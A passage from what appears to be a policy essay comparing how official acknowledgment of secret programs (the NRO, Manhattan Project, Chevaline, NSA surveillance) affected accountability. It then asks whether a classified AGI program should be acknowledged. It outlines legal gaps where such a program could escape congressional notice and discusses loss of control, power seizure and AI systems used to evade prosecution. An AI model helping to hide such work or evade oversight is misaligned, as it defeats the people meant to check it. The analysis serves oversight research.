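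Some advocates of openness dislike this search for a middle ground. The National Security Archive's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) described Pozen's conclusion, that a vast space lies between full exposure and total concealment, as "very troubling" for supporters of freedom of information. Their concern is understandable, since a government that can satisfy critics with a general notice has less reason to release anything else. Rudesill's proposal for secret law suggests that each notice could carry an expiry date, after which officials would have to publish the details or persuade the overseers to extend the secrecy.

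## What changed once existence was admitted

If the public can hold only acknowledged bodies to account, officials should rarely face consequences for something their government still hides, and admitting it should make consequences more likely. Four cases test this: the NRO's troubles with Congress after 1992, the Manhattan Project, Britain's Chevaline missile upgrade and the NSA's surveillance of Americans after 2001. In most of these cases, people already knew about the agency or department but not the secret program inside it, so the cases also test whether knowing about an agency is enough to hold it to account.

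### A secret building for an acknowledged agency

A few members of Congress knew about the NRO long before the public did. In *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office*, Laurie (2001) cites Melvin Laird, who was in the House when the office began and recalled that only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew of the office and its funding. In the 1960s the subcommittees responsible for intelligence met about five times a year, and most of their staff had no clearance. Some members preferred this, including Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who spoke of information that, as a legislator and a citizen, he "would rather not have".

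The permanent intelligence committees of the late 1970s gave the NRO regular overseers with cleared staff. According to Moreno (2015), in *Westfields—Separating Facts from Flamboyant Headlines*, senators pressed the office to bring its scattered programs together, and in September 1990 the NRO told the Senate committee's chairman that it would move everyone into a new headquarters. It bought 68 acres in Chantilly, Virginia, that November. Rockwell International, an aerospace company, built the complex so that outsiders would take it for company offices. The complex stayed secret for almost two years after the Pentagon acknowledged the NRO in 1992.

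Senate staff worked out the project's scale through an audit. The committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, and its vice chairman, John Warner, had asked for a survey of all the intelligence agencies' buildings, and from late April 1994 the auditors concentrated on Chantilly. Warner heard their findings on July 26, and the two senators soon asked the administration to make the matter public. President Bill Clinton declassified the project, the government announced it on August 8, and the committee held an open hearing two days later.

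The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing transcript, *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), records what the committee had been able to learn. In November 1992 the NRO told staff that the complex would have four towers and cost $175 per square foot, but gave no total. At that price, 1.06 million square feet would cost about $186 million. In May or June 1994 the auditors received a chart that put the budget at $347 million, and by the day of the announcement the figure was $310 million. The NRO had never presented the building as a separate project. It paid for the work from its "base" budget, which covered running costs, and Senator Howard Metzenbaum said the office had trouble adding up the total when the auditors asked for it.

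Congress had tried to prevent this. A conference report for fiscal 1991 required the NRO to get prior approval for land and buildings, and another, for fiscal 1994, required full details of each program, not just the changes from the year before. The next budget request still included the headquarters in the base budget.

The Associated Press reported in *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) that the congressional overseers had not known about the building. Warner corrected this at the hearing, saying that he and his colleagues had known the NRO was building in northern Virginia, but not how large or expensive the complex would be. He added that Congress could have cut off the money in any of those years, and DeConcini admitted that the committee should have asked more questions. Members of the House intelligence committee thought the NRO had told them enough,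 and one called the charge of deception "absolutely erroneous".

In November 1994 a joint review by the Defense Department and the CIA found, according to Moreno, that the price was reasonable and that the NRO had not misled Congress, but that the project lacked adequate oversight and the office's reports were often unclear. The Senate committee maintained that the review had confirmed its own findings, including its complaint that the complex was far too big. Laurie and Moreno wrote for the NRO's history office and may be inclined to defend the agency, but Warner's statement supports their view that Congress had been careless as well as poorly informed.

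This episode had modest consequences for the NRO. On August 12, DeConcini and Warner proposed to cap the project at $310 million and to withhold $50 million of the office's other funds until the executive branch finished its review (Congressional Record, *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557*, 1994). Congress then required the intelligence agencies to list any construction project costing more than $750,000 separately in the budget.

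Overseers with security clearances started these events, since the auditors did their work while the project was still secret. Acknowledgment of the NRO helped the overseers take their complaint to the public. Metzenbaum recalled that committee members had once been forbidden even to say the office's initials, which would have made an open hearing impossible. Dan Glickman, the House committee's chairman, pointed out that it was also harder to explain why the NRO's address should be secret once the office itself was public. But Senator Bob Kerrey said that the administration could still have kept the project classified for years more, in which case the public would have been "none the wiser".

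Publicity also informed overseers who had not received the secret briefings. Senator Richard Bryan, a new member of the committee, said he was shocked to read about the building in the newspaper.

### The unspent billions

The headquarters inquiry led the Senate committee to examine the NRO's accounts. Congress had been paying in advance for satellite programs that took years to complete, and when the work ran late, the money stayed with the program offices, each of which kept its own books. In September 1995 the Los Angeles Times reported a surplus of more than $1 billion, and perhaps as much as $1.7 billion (*Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund*, 1995). The estimate passed $2 billion in January 1996. In May, Larry Combest, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, confirmed a figure of $4 billion in a debate printed in the Congressional Record. Laurie puts the surplus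 at $3.7 billion.

Nobody seems to have stolen anything. John Deutch, then director of central intelligence, looked into the NRO's unspent money in the summer of 1995 and found nothing illegal, and he gave the office a new chief financial officer. Representative Norman Dicks blamed "lousy bookkeeping". Representative Barney Frank suspected that the surplus was deliberate, because money left over in one program could later pay for another.

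Accounts are less clear about how much the overseers had been told. Deutch testified that the NRO had reported the balances to Congress every year, but had ignored them when it asked for new money. Laurie writes that the program offices did not share the figures with the committees. Dicks complained that nobody had properly told Congress the total, which may explain the difference. If so, the committees had some of the figures for years and failed to add them up.

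At an open hearing on February 22, 1996, the Senate committee's new chairman, Arlen Specter, asked Deutch why the public could not know the size of the surplus. Newspapers had been printing estimates for five months. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (1996) records Deutch's reply that the number would mislead people unless they also knew the NRO's whole budget, which might reveal how many satellites it launched. Specter argued that inspectors and committee members were too few to check everything, and that public figures would let reporters and citizens help. When Specter asked about dismissals, Deutch said that no one in the NRO's leadership had lost a job.

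Four days later, Deutch and Defense Secretary William Perry removed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill. According to Lewthwaite's *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*, Deutch and Perry said they wanted to restore the office's credibility, and Harris and Hill would get other jobs in the intelligence agencies. Deutch had known about the surplus for more than half a year, so the timing suggests that a public hearing prompted him to act, though he may also have been waiting for better figures.

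Congress removed $1.2 billion from the NRO's budget and later used $820 million of the office's money for the peacekeeping operation in Bosnia. It also limited the funds that the NRO could carry forward to one month's worth. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a law passed in October 1996 required the national intelligence agencies to report regularly on how they carried out their budgets. By 1999, Laurie writes, other departments were copying the NRO's financial system.

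This is the best evidence in any of these cases that acknowledgment helps. Within four years of the announcement, the NRO had faced hostile public hearings and lost control of some of its money, and its two top officials had been removed. No comparable public inquiry had examined the office in its first thirty years. But the end of the Cold War could explain much of the change. Budgets were falling, legislators wanted savings, and a grand new headquarters would have attracted attention in any department. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned against excessive secrecy, concluded in *Get Smarter* that the headquarters affair had revealed the "profound limitations" of congressional oversight.

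Those limitations remained in 2004, when four Democratic senators protested a secret spy program whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. Press reports identified it as a stealth satellite. Jay Rockefeller said that the Senate intelligence committee had voted to end the program two years in a row and that the appropriations committees had overruled it. Democracy Now! (2004) quoted him as saying that he could not discuss such programs on the Senate floor. He therefore had to oppose the program in public without telling voters what it was, even though the satellite agency's existence was no longer secret.

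Official records also came out slowly. Inspectors completed a joint inspection of the NRO's management in July 1996, and the government released the report to a FOIA requester in April 2018. The Black Vault's *1996 Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* reproduces the report.

### The Manhattan Project

The American government hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from almost all of Congress. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The Army ran it through an engineering district with an uninformative name and at first paid for it out of general funds. When the sums grew too large for that, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues told three House leaders about the project in February 1944 and four senators that June. These legislators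 helped get the money approved without telling the other members what it was for.

In 1943 Senator Harry Truman was leading an investigation of war spending, and his staff began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945. The following month, five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of them was George Mahon, who later chaired the committee and, according to Laird, warned colleagues to keep the NRO secret.

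The secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, so most legislators knew less about the bomb than Joseph Stalin did. Soviet agents had already penetrated the project when officials wrote its internal history in 1944, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017) notes in an item on a newly released page of that history. Those officials believed that they had stopped foreign spies from obtaining any substantial information.

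The White House acknowledged the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, sixteen hours after an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima. Six days later the War Department released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a technical account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It described how the project had worked and which scientific problems it had solved, but left out the design of the bomb. Smyth wrote in his preface that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens". The project's commander, General Leslie Groves, valued the report for setting a limit on what his scientists could say in public.

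The acknowledgment of the Manhattan Project quickly produced a public argument. The War Department backed a bill that would have allowed military officers to help run atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress chose civilian control instead. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission and a joint congressional committee to oversee it. Citizens and legislators influenced the outcome only a year after most of them had first heard of the project.

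They had much less influence over what had already happened. No legislature or court made the project's leaders answer for the decision to build the bomb or to use it, and few people wanted an inquiry after the war was won. The bombing had made silence impossible, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of the official statement. But people did learn from the statement and the Smyth Report what kind of program they were arguing about, which they could not have learned from the bombing alone.

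### Chevaline

Britain's government began work on its own atomic bomb in much the same way. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five ministers secretly approved it in January 1947, according to a British Academy chronology, and the defence minister disclosed it to the Commons in May 1948. Ministers took much longer to disclose Chevaline.

By the early 1970s, British officials feared that missile defenses around Moscow could stop the warheads on the Royal Navy's Polaris missiles. The Chevaline system would carry two hardened warheads and many decoys, so that the defenders could not tell which objects were warheads. Edward Heath's Conservative government chose the system in 1973, and the Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it. Small groups of ministers approved the spending. Parliament voted the money as part of the defence budget, without a separate figure for the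 project.

Britain's program to modernize its Polaris missiles was a fairly shallow secret. In June 1979 Francis Pym, the defence secretary in Margaret Thatcher's new government, told MPs that he would continue it (Hansard, 1979). They could tell that the government was working on the missiles, but not that the program had become one of the country's most expensive weapons projects.

On January 24, 1980, Pym told the Commons the project's name, Chevaline, and said that it would cost about £1,000 million in all and that its development was close to completion, according to Hansard (1980). He also said that the debate was the first in the House on nuclear defence for fifteen years. When an MP asked a week later for the cost in each year since 1970, Pym refused, because the figures would reveal the project's timetable. He added in the same answer that spending was already past its peak (Hansard,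 1980). By the time Parliament learned the cost, canceling the project would have saved very little.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, reported on Chevaline in 1982. An early estimate had put the cost at £175 million in 1972 prices. Inflation explained much of the rise, but the project had also run late and far over budget. The committee criticized the Ministry of Defence for its management and for failing to tell Parliament about such a large expense. The ministry then began giving the committee a yearly statement on its biggest projects.

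Criticism in a report was a mild penalty for secretly spending a billion pounds, and no minister or official lost a job. Both main parties had kept the secret in office, so neither gained much by pursuing it. The timing of the admission also suited the government, because Pym used the same speech to prepare MPs for a replacement for Polaris that might cost £4 billion to £5 billion. Still, the committee could not have published its criticism while the project was secret, and ministers explained the replacement program at its start instead of its end. In July 1980 the Ministry of Defence (1980) published its reasons for choosing the American Trident missile.

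The improvement did not extend to all secret spending. In 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell revealed that the government had hidden the cost of Zircon, a planned spy satellite, from Parliament. Ministers canceled the satellite that year because it was too expensive. The Public Accounts Committee warned in *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024) that Parliament still could not properly examine spending on nuclear weapons and special forces, although the existence of both is common knowledge.

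### Warrantless surveillance by a known agency

By 2001 the NSA was about as openly acknowledged as an intelligence agency can be. It had a statute, a website and two permanent congressional committees to oversee it, and hearings in 1975 had made its earlier abuses widely known. Yet in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized it to intercept some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the court approval that the 1978 surveillance law required. He also let it collect records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. Only a few members of Congress heard about the program.

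Insiders forced one change to the surveillance program while it was still secret. In March 2004, Justice Department leaders concluded that part of the program was illegal and refused to approve it. Several of them, including the deputy attorney general, James Comey, were ready to resign. Bush gave way and suspended the bulk collection of internet records, which resumed that July with the approval of the secret surveillance court. Most of the collection continued, and the public could not judge the compromise.

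The *New York Times* revealed the interceptions in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. Bush acknowledged them the next day but said nothing about the bulk records. A federal judge in Detroit ruled the interceptions illegal in August 2006. An appeals court dismissed the case in July 2007 because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had listened to them. By then the administration had moved the program under the surveillance court. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of the same surveillance without individual warrants and protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

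Acknowledgment therefore led to a public debate in which the government won most of what it wanted. That outcome is compatible with accountability, since a forum that can judge a program can also approve it. The case is a weaker example of officials facing consequences, because nobody who had approved the original program was penalized for bypassing the 1978 law.

The collection of telephone records stayed secret for longer. *USA Today* described it in May 2006, but the government did not confirm the story. The surveillance court began approving the collection that month and kept renewing its approval, and the intelligence committees received briefings. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden of the Senate committee asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew the answer but could not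 reveal it. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and added that it did not do so "wittingly".

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. Clapper acknowledged the program the next day and later apologized to the committee for an erroneous answer, but he kept his post. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, published the first detailed public assessment of the program. The board found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

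### Two lawsuits with Clapper's name

The effect of the admission on the courts was easier to see, because the Supreme Court had rejected another surveillance case only three months before Snowden's leak. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged the 2008 law. They argued that their work involved the kinds of foreigners the NSA was likely to target, and some said they were already traveling abroad to avoid talking by phone. The justices voted 5 to 4 to dismiss the case. To have standing, the right to sue, the challengers needed an injury that had happened or was "certainly impending". The majority thought they were only guessing that the NSA would intercept their communications.

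The ACLU sued over the telephone records six days after the leak. The government had admitted that the leaked order was genuine, and the ACLU was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in it, so the group did not have to guess whether its records had been collected. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit held that the group had standing and that the law the government relied on had never authorized bulk collection. The court did not immediately halt the program because Congress was already debating it. The USA Freedom Act became law on June 2, less than a month after the ruling, and the bulk collection ended that November.

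Both lawsuits concerned an agency whose existence nobody doubted. The ACLU was helped by a much more specific admission, that the NSA was collecting the records of all customers of a particular company. The company's identity mattered that August in *Obama v. Klayman*, when the D.C. Circuit lifted an injunction against the same program. The plaintiffs were customers of Verizon Wireless, and the government had acknowledged only an order to Verizon Business Network Services.

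The admission only partly explains why the two cases ended differently, because the programs also differed. The telephone program took nearly everyone's records, so admitting that it existed came close to admitting that it had taken the ACLU's. The 2008 law allowed surveillance of selected foreigners, so a general admission would still have left Amnesty's lawyers unsure whether the NSA had intercepted their communications.

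Even a detailed admission may not be enough for a court to rule on whether a program is lawful. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over "upstream" surveillance, in which the agency takes messages from the main cables of the internet. The government had acknowledged this surveillance and described in general terms how it worked. Wikimedia argued that its traffic was so large and so widely spread that the NSA must have copied some of it. In September 2021 the Fourth Circuit agreed that the foundation had enough evidence of standing to continue, but ended the case, accepting that the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in February 2023, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

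### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by whether the government had admitted the particular project or activity. A critical report or an adverse ruling counts as holding someone to account.

| | Someone held to account | Nobody held to account |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | NRO headquarters and surplus, 1994–96; Chevaline, 1982; NSA telephone records, 2015 | Manhattan Project after August 1945; NSA interceptions after 2005; NSA upstream surveillance |
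| Secret | NSA internet records, 2004, but only to insiders | Manhattan Project during the war; Chevaline before 1980; NSA telephone records before June 2013 |

The public knew the parent agency or department in every case in the table, so that knowledge was clearly not enough to ensure accountability. Admission of the activity was not enough either, as the top right cell shows, but outsiders imposed consequences only after it. That pattern supports the view that acknowledgment is close to necessary for accountability to the public, though the bottom left cell shows that insiders can sometimes restrain a program without it.

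Several entries would move if "consequence" were defined differently. If it required someone to lose a post, only the NRO's leaders would count, and even they got other jobs. If it included new laws, the Manhattan Project and the NSA's interceptions would belong on the left.

The evidence for any general rule is thin because there are only a few cases, all from two countries. The admissions also often resulted from existing pressure. Clinton declassified the NRO's headquarters because senators had demanded it, and Clapper confirmed the telephone program because a newspaper had printed the court order. The same pressure might have produced some of the consequences without an official statement. The best sign that the statement itself mattered is *Klayman*, in which two sets of customers fared differently because the government had confirmed one company's role and not the other's.

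The cases are also a biased sample, because all of them eventually became public. The sample omits any illegal program that a cleared committee stopped without outsiders hearing of it, which would belong in the bottom left cell. It also omits any program that escaped all control and stayed hidden. Congress keeps some of its most sensitive records closed for fifty years, so historians may not learn for decades which kind of missing case is more common.

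## Should a classified AGI program be acknowledged?

An AGI program could be one of those missing cases. A successfully hidden program would leave the same public record as no program at all, so silence is not evidence either way. As of December 2026, the record contains a public call for such a program and three acknowledged government AI efforts that are easy to mistake for one.

### What the public record contains

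In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission can only make recommendations, and its comparison leaves open whether the new program should copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy or just its speed and budget.

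President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and works with universities and companies on an AI platform for research in fields like biotechnology and critical minerals. Seven of the 26 challenges the department has published for the mission concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. For example, AI would search the department's archive of weapons tests, including classified results. The mission is therefore an acknowledged program with some classified work. Its stated purpose is to speed up science with AI, which is different from building a system that can do nearly all human cognitive work.

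In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" on their websites and in reports and job titles. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, as CBS News reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. It will consult AI companies, public interest groups, religious organizations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

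The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, supplies AI tools to the armed forces. In November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office's redesigned website listed only two leaders, fewer than earlier versions. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and battlefield intelligence. The office is publicly acknowledged, but a legislator would now have more trouble finding out who is responsible for Maven than before the redesign.

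The new vocabulary also makes any future admission harder to interpret. An official could truthfully tell a reporter that the Pentagon has a "super intelligence" program and mean software that schedules truck repairs. An acknowledgment would be useful only if it described what the program is meant to build.

### Where the law could put a hidden program

The Defense Department protects its most sensitive work through special access programs, which are closed to anyone not on an approved list, even people with the same clearance as those on it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes three levels. The Pentagon may admit that an acknowledged program exists while keeping its work classified. An unacknowledged program's existence is itself classified, as it once was for Timber Wind, a project to develop a nuclear rocket. A waived program, the most sensitive kind, is also exempt from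 the normal reports to Congress.

Congress must be told about an unacknowledged program even though the public is not. Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon cannot start a special access program until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and waited 30 days. If the defense secretary decides that including some information in a report would harm national security, he can leave it out and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such people. The statute also lists the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so the number could reach twelve if different members hold those positions on the subcommittees.

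Those members may have some help from staff. The U.S. Air Force policy directive *AFPD16-7* (2017) allows access to waived programs for the chairs, senior minority members and staff directors of the defense and intelligence committees. This partly addresses Pozen's complaint that congressional leaders in the Bush years heard about surveillance without expert staff.

Outside the Pentagon, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, has a similar 30-day rule. But under another section of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, its administrator can waive the notice and the wait by informing the same committee leaders. The Pentagon's statute does not list the wait among the requirements that the defense secretary can waive. A 2022 law, also in Title 50, covers secret programs in parts of the government that earlier laws missed, including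 any that the president sets up directly.

| Home of the program | Members of Congress told | Limits on starting |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, acknowledged or unacknowledged | Armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | 30-day wait |
| Defense Department, waived | Full information only to those committees' chairs and senior minority members | 30-day wait |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | The same committees, or only their leaders under a waiver | 30-day wait, unless waived |
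| Other bodies under the 2022 law | The Speaker, the House minority leader and the Senate's two party leaders | 30-day wait; no spending before a briefing |

The intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs, and the House and Senate intelligence committees oversee them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*, some have public names, but only people with approved access know of the unacknowledged ones.

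These rules leave at least two gaps that an AGI program might fit into. First, a special access program can contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects. Officials could start an AGI effort inside a program the committees already knew about, and whether the committees learned of it would depend on how fully the department described the program's parts. The Pentagon's statute once required yearly reports on every program's costs and milestones, but according to a note printed with it, this requirement ended in December 2021. The committees can still ask for the same information.

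The other gap concerns private companies. Suppose a company trains an AGI system with its own money and tells only a few people in the White House. It is unclear whether the government would have "established" a program, and the 2022 law could not block funding because no public money would be spent. FOIA does not cover the company's files. This might be the way to hide an AGI program that involves the fewest people outside the executive branch.

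Acknowledgment may also be the most practical option, because the cost of a fully public-funded program would be hard to hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) notes that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure that year, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and predicts that a national project would cost significantly more than that each year. Officials hid the cost of the Manhattan Project with the help of a few legislators, but officials today could not hide hundreds of billions of dollars in another department's budget.

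### What the published proposals would disclose

Several writers have described how a government AGI project should work, but most of them say little about whether to announce it.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He wanted this project because he thought private companies could not keep their work from Chinese spies and no chief executive should control a technology comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

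Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that officials had hidden the Manhattan Project from Congress, and added, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." He suggested that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. He seems to have been thinking mainly about Congress, and did not say that the government should tell the public. But his plan would probably make the project public. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and it is hard to see how the Senate could confirm the head of a project it could not name.

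Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than a hundred specialists, including intelligence officers and researchers at AI companies. They concluded that the Energy Department was the most likely owner of a national project, in partnership with companies. They wanted the project's overseers to talk directly to its researchers, because some companies already used their policy staff to filter what officials heard. They also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems.

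Harris and Harris came close to calling for acknowledgment. They thought the United States would gain an advantage over China by "publicly committing to credible, democratically accountable oversight", which the government cannot do for a project it has not acknowledged. But they also wanted officials to tightly restrict information about major decisions, and they warned that FOIA requests and local government records could expose a data center's weaknesses. Under their plan, the public would know about the project and its overseers but very little about what it decided.

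Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asked how to make such a project safer if it did. Her main proposal was for Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts by statute. The project could not train a much larger model, or use a new one internally, until the board accepted a written argument that this was safe. She also suggested a special inspector general. Under existing law, the Pentagon inspector general's twice-yearly findings go to Congress and then become public, except for parts whose release would threaten national security.

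Her paper doesn't discuss an announcement, but these institutions would make one hard to avoid. A public statute would create the board, and if Congress copied the nuclear safety board she used as her model, the Senate would confirm its members. Congress could in theory put the provisions in a classified annex, but that would defeat much of their purpose.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, is the only one of these writers who argued directly against secrecy, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He was mostly concerned with a company, rather than a state laboratory, that keeps AGI to itself and brings in the White House. He wanted company leaders to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Under his proposal, a company whose systems passed certain scores would publish the abilities of its best internal models, give at least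 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, and publish its reasons for believing that it was not endangering the public.

These measures go far beyond admitting that a program exists. They would also let the public learn of an AGI project through its results, even if the government never named a responsible office. Kokotajlo did not want companies to release the models themselves, because terrorists could then use them.

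### Few insiders and little time

AGI differs from satellites and codebreaking partly because so few people may need to know about it. The Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce, but Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred, and Kokotajlo expected only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the newest systems were trustworthy. Automated research could reduce the number further. One researcher told Harris and Harris that the only person with access at OpenAI might eventually be "literally" its president, Greg Brockman.

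A small group is less likely to leak. If each of *n* insiders independently has a probability *r* of disclosing the program over some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table assumes that *r* is 0.5 percent over six months and 1 percent over a year.

| People who understand the program | Chance of a disclosure in six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
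| 50 | 22% | 39% |
| 500 | 92% | 99% |

The rates are invented, and real insiders influence each other. The much larger Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public during the war. But the calculation shows why leaks may be a poor safeguard against a classified AGI program. Leaks exposed the NSA's surveillance only after years, and a program with fifty knowledgeable staff could easily finish its work before anyone spoke up.

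Insiders can also refuse to cooperate, as the Justice Department's leaders did over surveillance in 2004. If AI systems do most of the work, fewer people will be able to refuse. Kokotajlo noted that a secret project would have to decide whether its AI systems should report wrongdoing to the government or the public, but a handful of people would make that decision too.

There may also be little time for oversight. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it, and expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer while they used the system to build more powerful ones. Traditional oversight is slow by comparison. The Senate committee took years to notice the NRO's unspent billions, and Parliament did not learn the price of Chevaline until the work was nearly complete.

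The reporting rules for secret programs have the same weakness. The 2022 law requires a report to congressional leaders by February 1 each year. If a program began training a system in March and had automated its own research by September, the next regular report would not be due until the following February. The leaders would have been told about the program before it started and could ask for more briefings. But someone has to think of asking, and the outside experts most likely to do so don't know the program exists.

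Colaresi's proposal to investigate secret work afterwards suits AGI less well than a failed satellite. Hastings-Woodhouse thought that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. A later inquiry could not undo such a loss, and the prospect of one might not deter officials who expected AGI to change who held power.

Kokotajlo estimated that openness would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the systems. Most of that benefit would come from access to models and safety arguments, which a government could still withhold after acknowledging the program. But acknowledgment alone would let outside researchers criticize the general plan and let legislators ask those researchers what to look for.

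Outsiders could also challenge an acknowledged program's reasons for haste. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. An AGI program might likewise accept a dangerous training run because an intelligence report put a rival three months behind. Academics who study that rival's chip supply might know the report was wrong, but they would have no reason to comment on a program they had never heard of.

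### Power over the overseers

A secret satellite agency can waste money or spy on people, but it cannot easily overpower the committees that fund it. All five writers worried that whoever controlled AGI might be able to overpower them. Harris and Harris imagined a political appointee with a four-year term gaining more power than any leader in history. Kokotajlo feared that leaders who had taken reckless risks might ask their AI systems how to avoid prosecution.

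Aschenbrenner responded to part of this concern in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the American government already has the military strength to seize absolute power but is restrained by courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders. He thought these institutions had proved themselves over centuries, whereas the special boards meant to govern AI companies had failed their first test.

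This is a good argument for government rather than private control, but it is also an argument against hiding the program. A judge cannot restrain a program that nobody has brought before a court, and an officer who doesn't know a system exists can hardly refuse an illegal order to use it. The armed forces are subject to those checks because everyone knows they exist and who commands them. A president who ran a secret AGI program with a dozen advisers would face only the checks that work in secret.

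Congressional notice provides one such check, but it works only if the notified members are willing and able to oppose the executive. For a program under the 2022 law, only four people must be told, and normally two of them belong to the president's party. They could block funding but could not easily tell colleagues why. If an appointee began to misuse the system, the four would have to either break the secrecy rules or rely on the executive branch to investigate itself.

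Acknowledging a classified AGI program would make a quiet seizure of power harder, because more people would be watching the program and would notice if the director was dismissed or the board stopped meeting. This reason seems stronger for an AGI program than it was for the NRO. Acknowledgment would not remove the danger, since the public might know about the program and still be unable to stop it.

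### Races and sabotage

The main objection is that an admission could provoke a rival government to speed up its own program or attack the American one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival that seemed close to dominating the others through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, the attackers might begin with espionage and cyberattacks and escalate if those failed.

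Secrecy helps against this only if the rival does not already know about the program. Every specialist who discussed the question with Harris and Harris agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project's energy use from its adversaries. Intelligence specialists also told them that splitting the computers among distant sites would leave the links between the sites too exposed. If China would detect the data center anyway, it would learn little from an official announcement except that it had guessed the purpose correctly.

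Kokotajlo used to think that announcing AGI milestones would make competitors race harder, but he came to believe that they were already going about as fast as they could. Both he and the Harrises expected Chinese intelligence to learn of American laboratories' work before the American public did.

These replies are weaker for a small program. A team of thirty that rents computers in a commercial data center may have no distinctive energy use, and a rival might not know about it. An announcement could hurt even a large program. If the United States said openly that it was building AGI, foreign enthusiasts might use this to argue for more money, or their leaders might be forced to respond. American officials once feared that admitting to satellite reconnaissance would force such a response. The mild reaction to Carter's announcement is only partly reassuring, because a photographic satellite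 threatens another government much less than a system that might give its owner permanent superiority.

Secrecy could also raise the risk of sabotage. A rival that finds a hidden program has to guess how advanced it is and what it is for, and may assume the worst. A public description of the program's purpose and limits might calm those fears if the rival believed it, although claims about AI are hard to verify. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that if the project ever paused because its systems looked dangerous, the United States should tell China and offer evidence. That conversation would be easier if the United States had already acknowledged the project.

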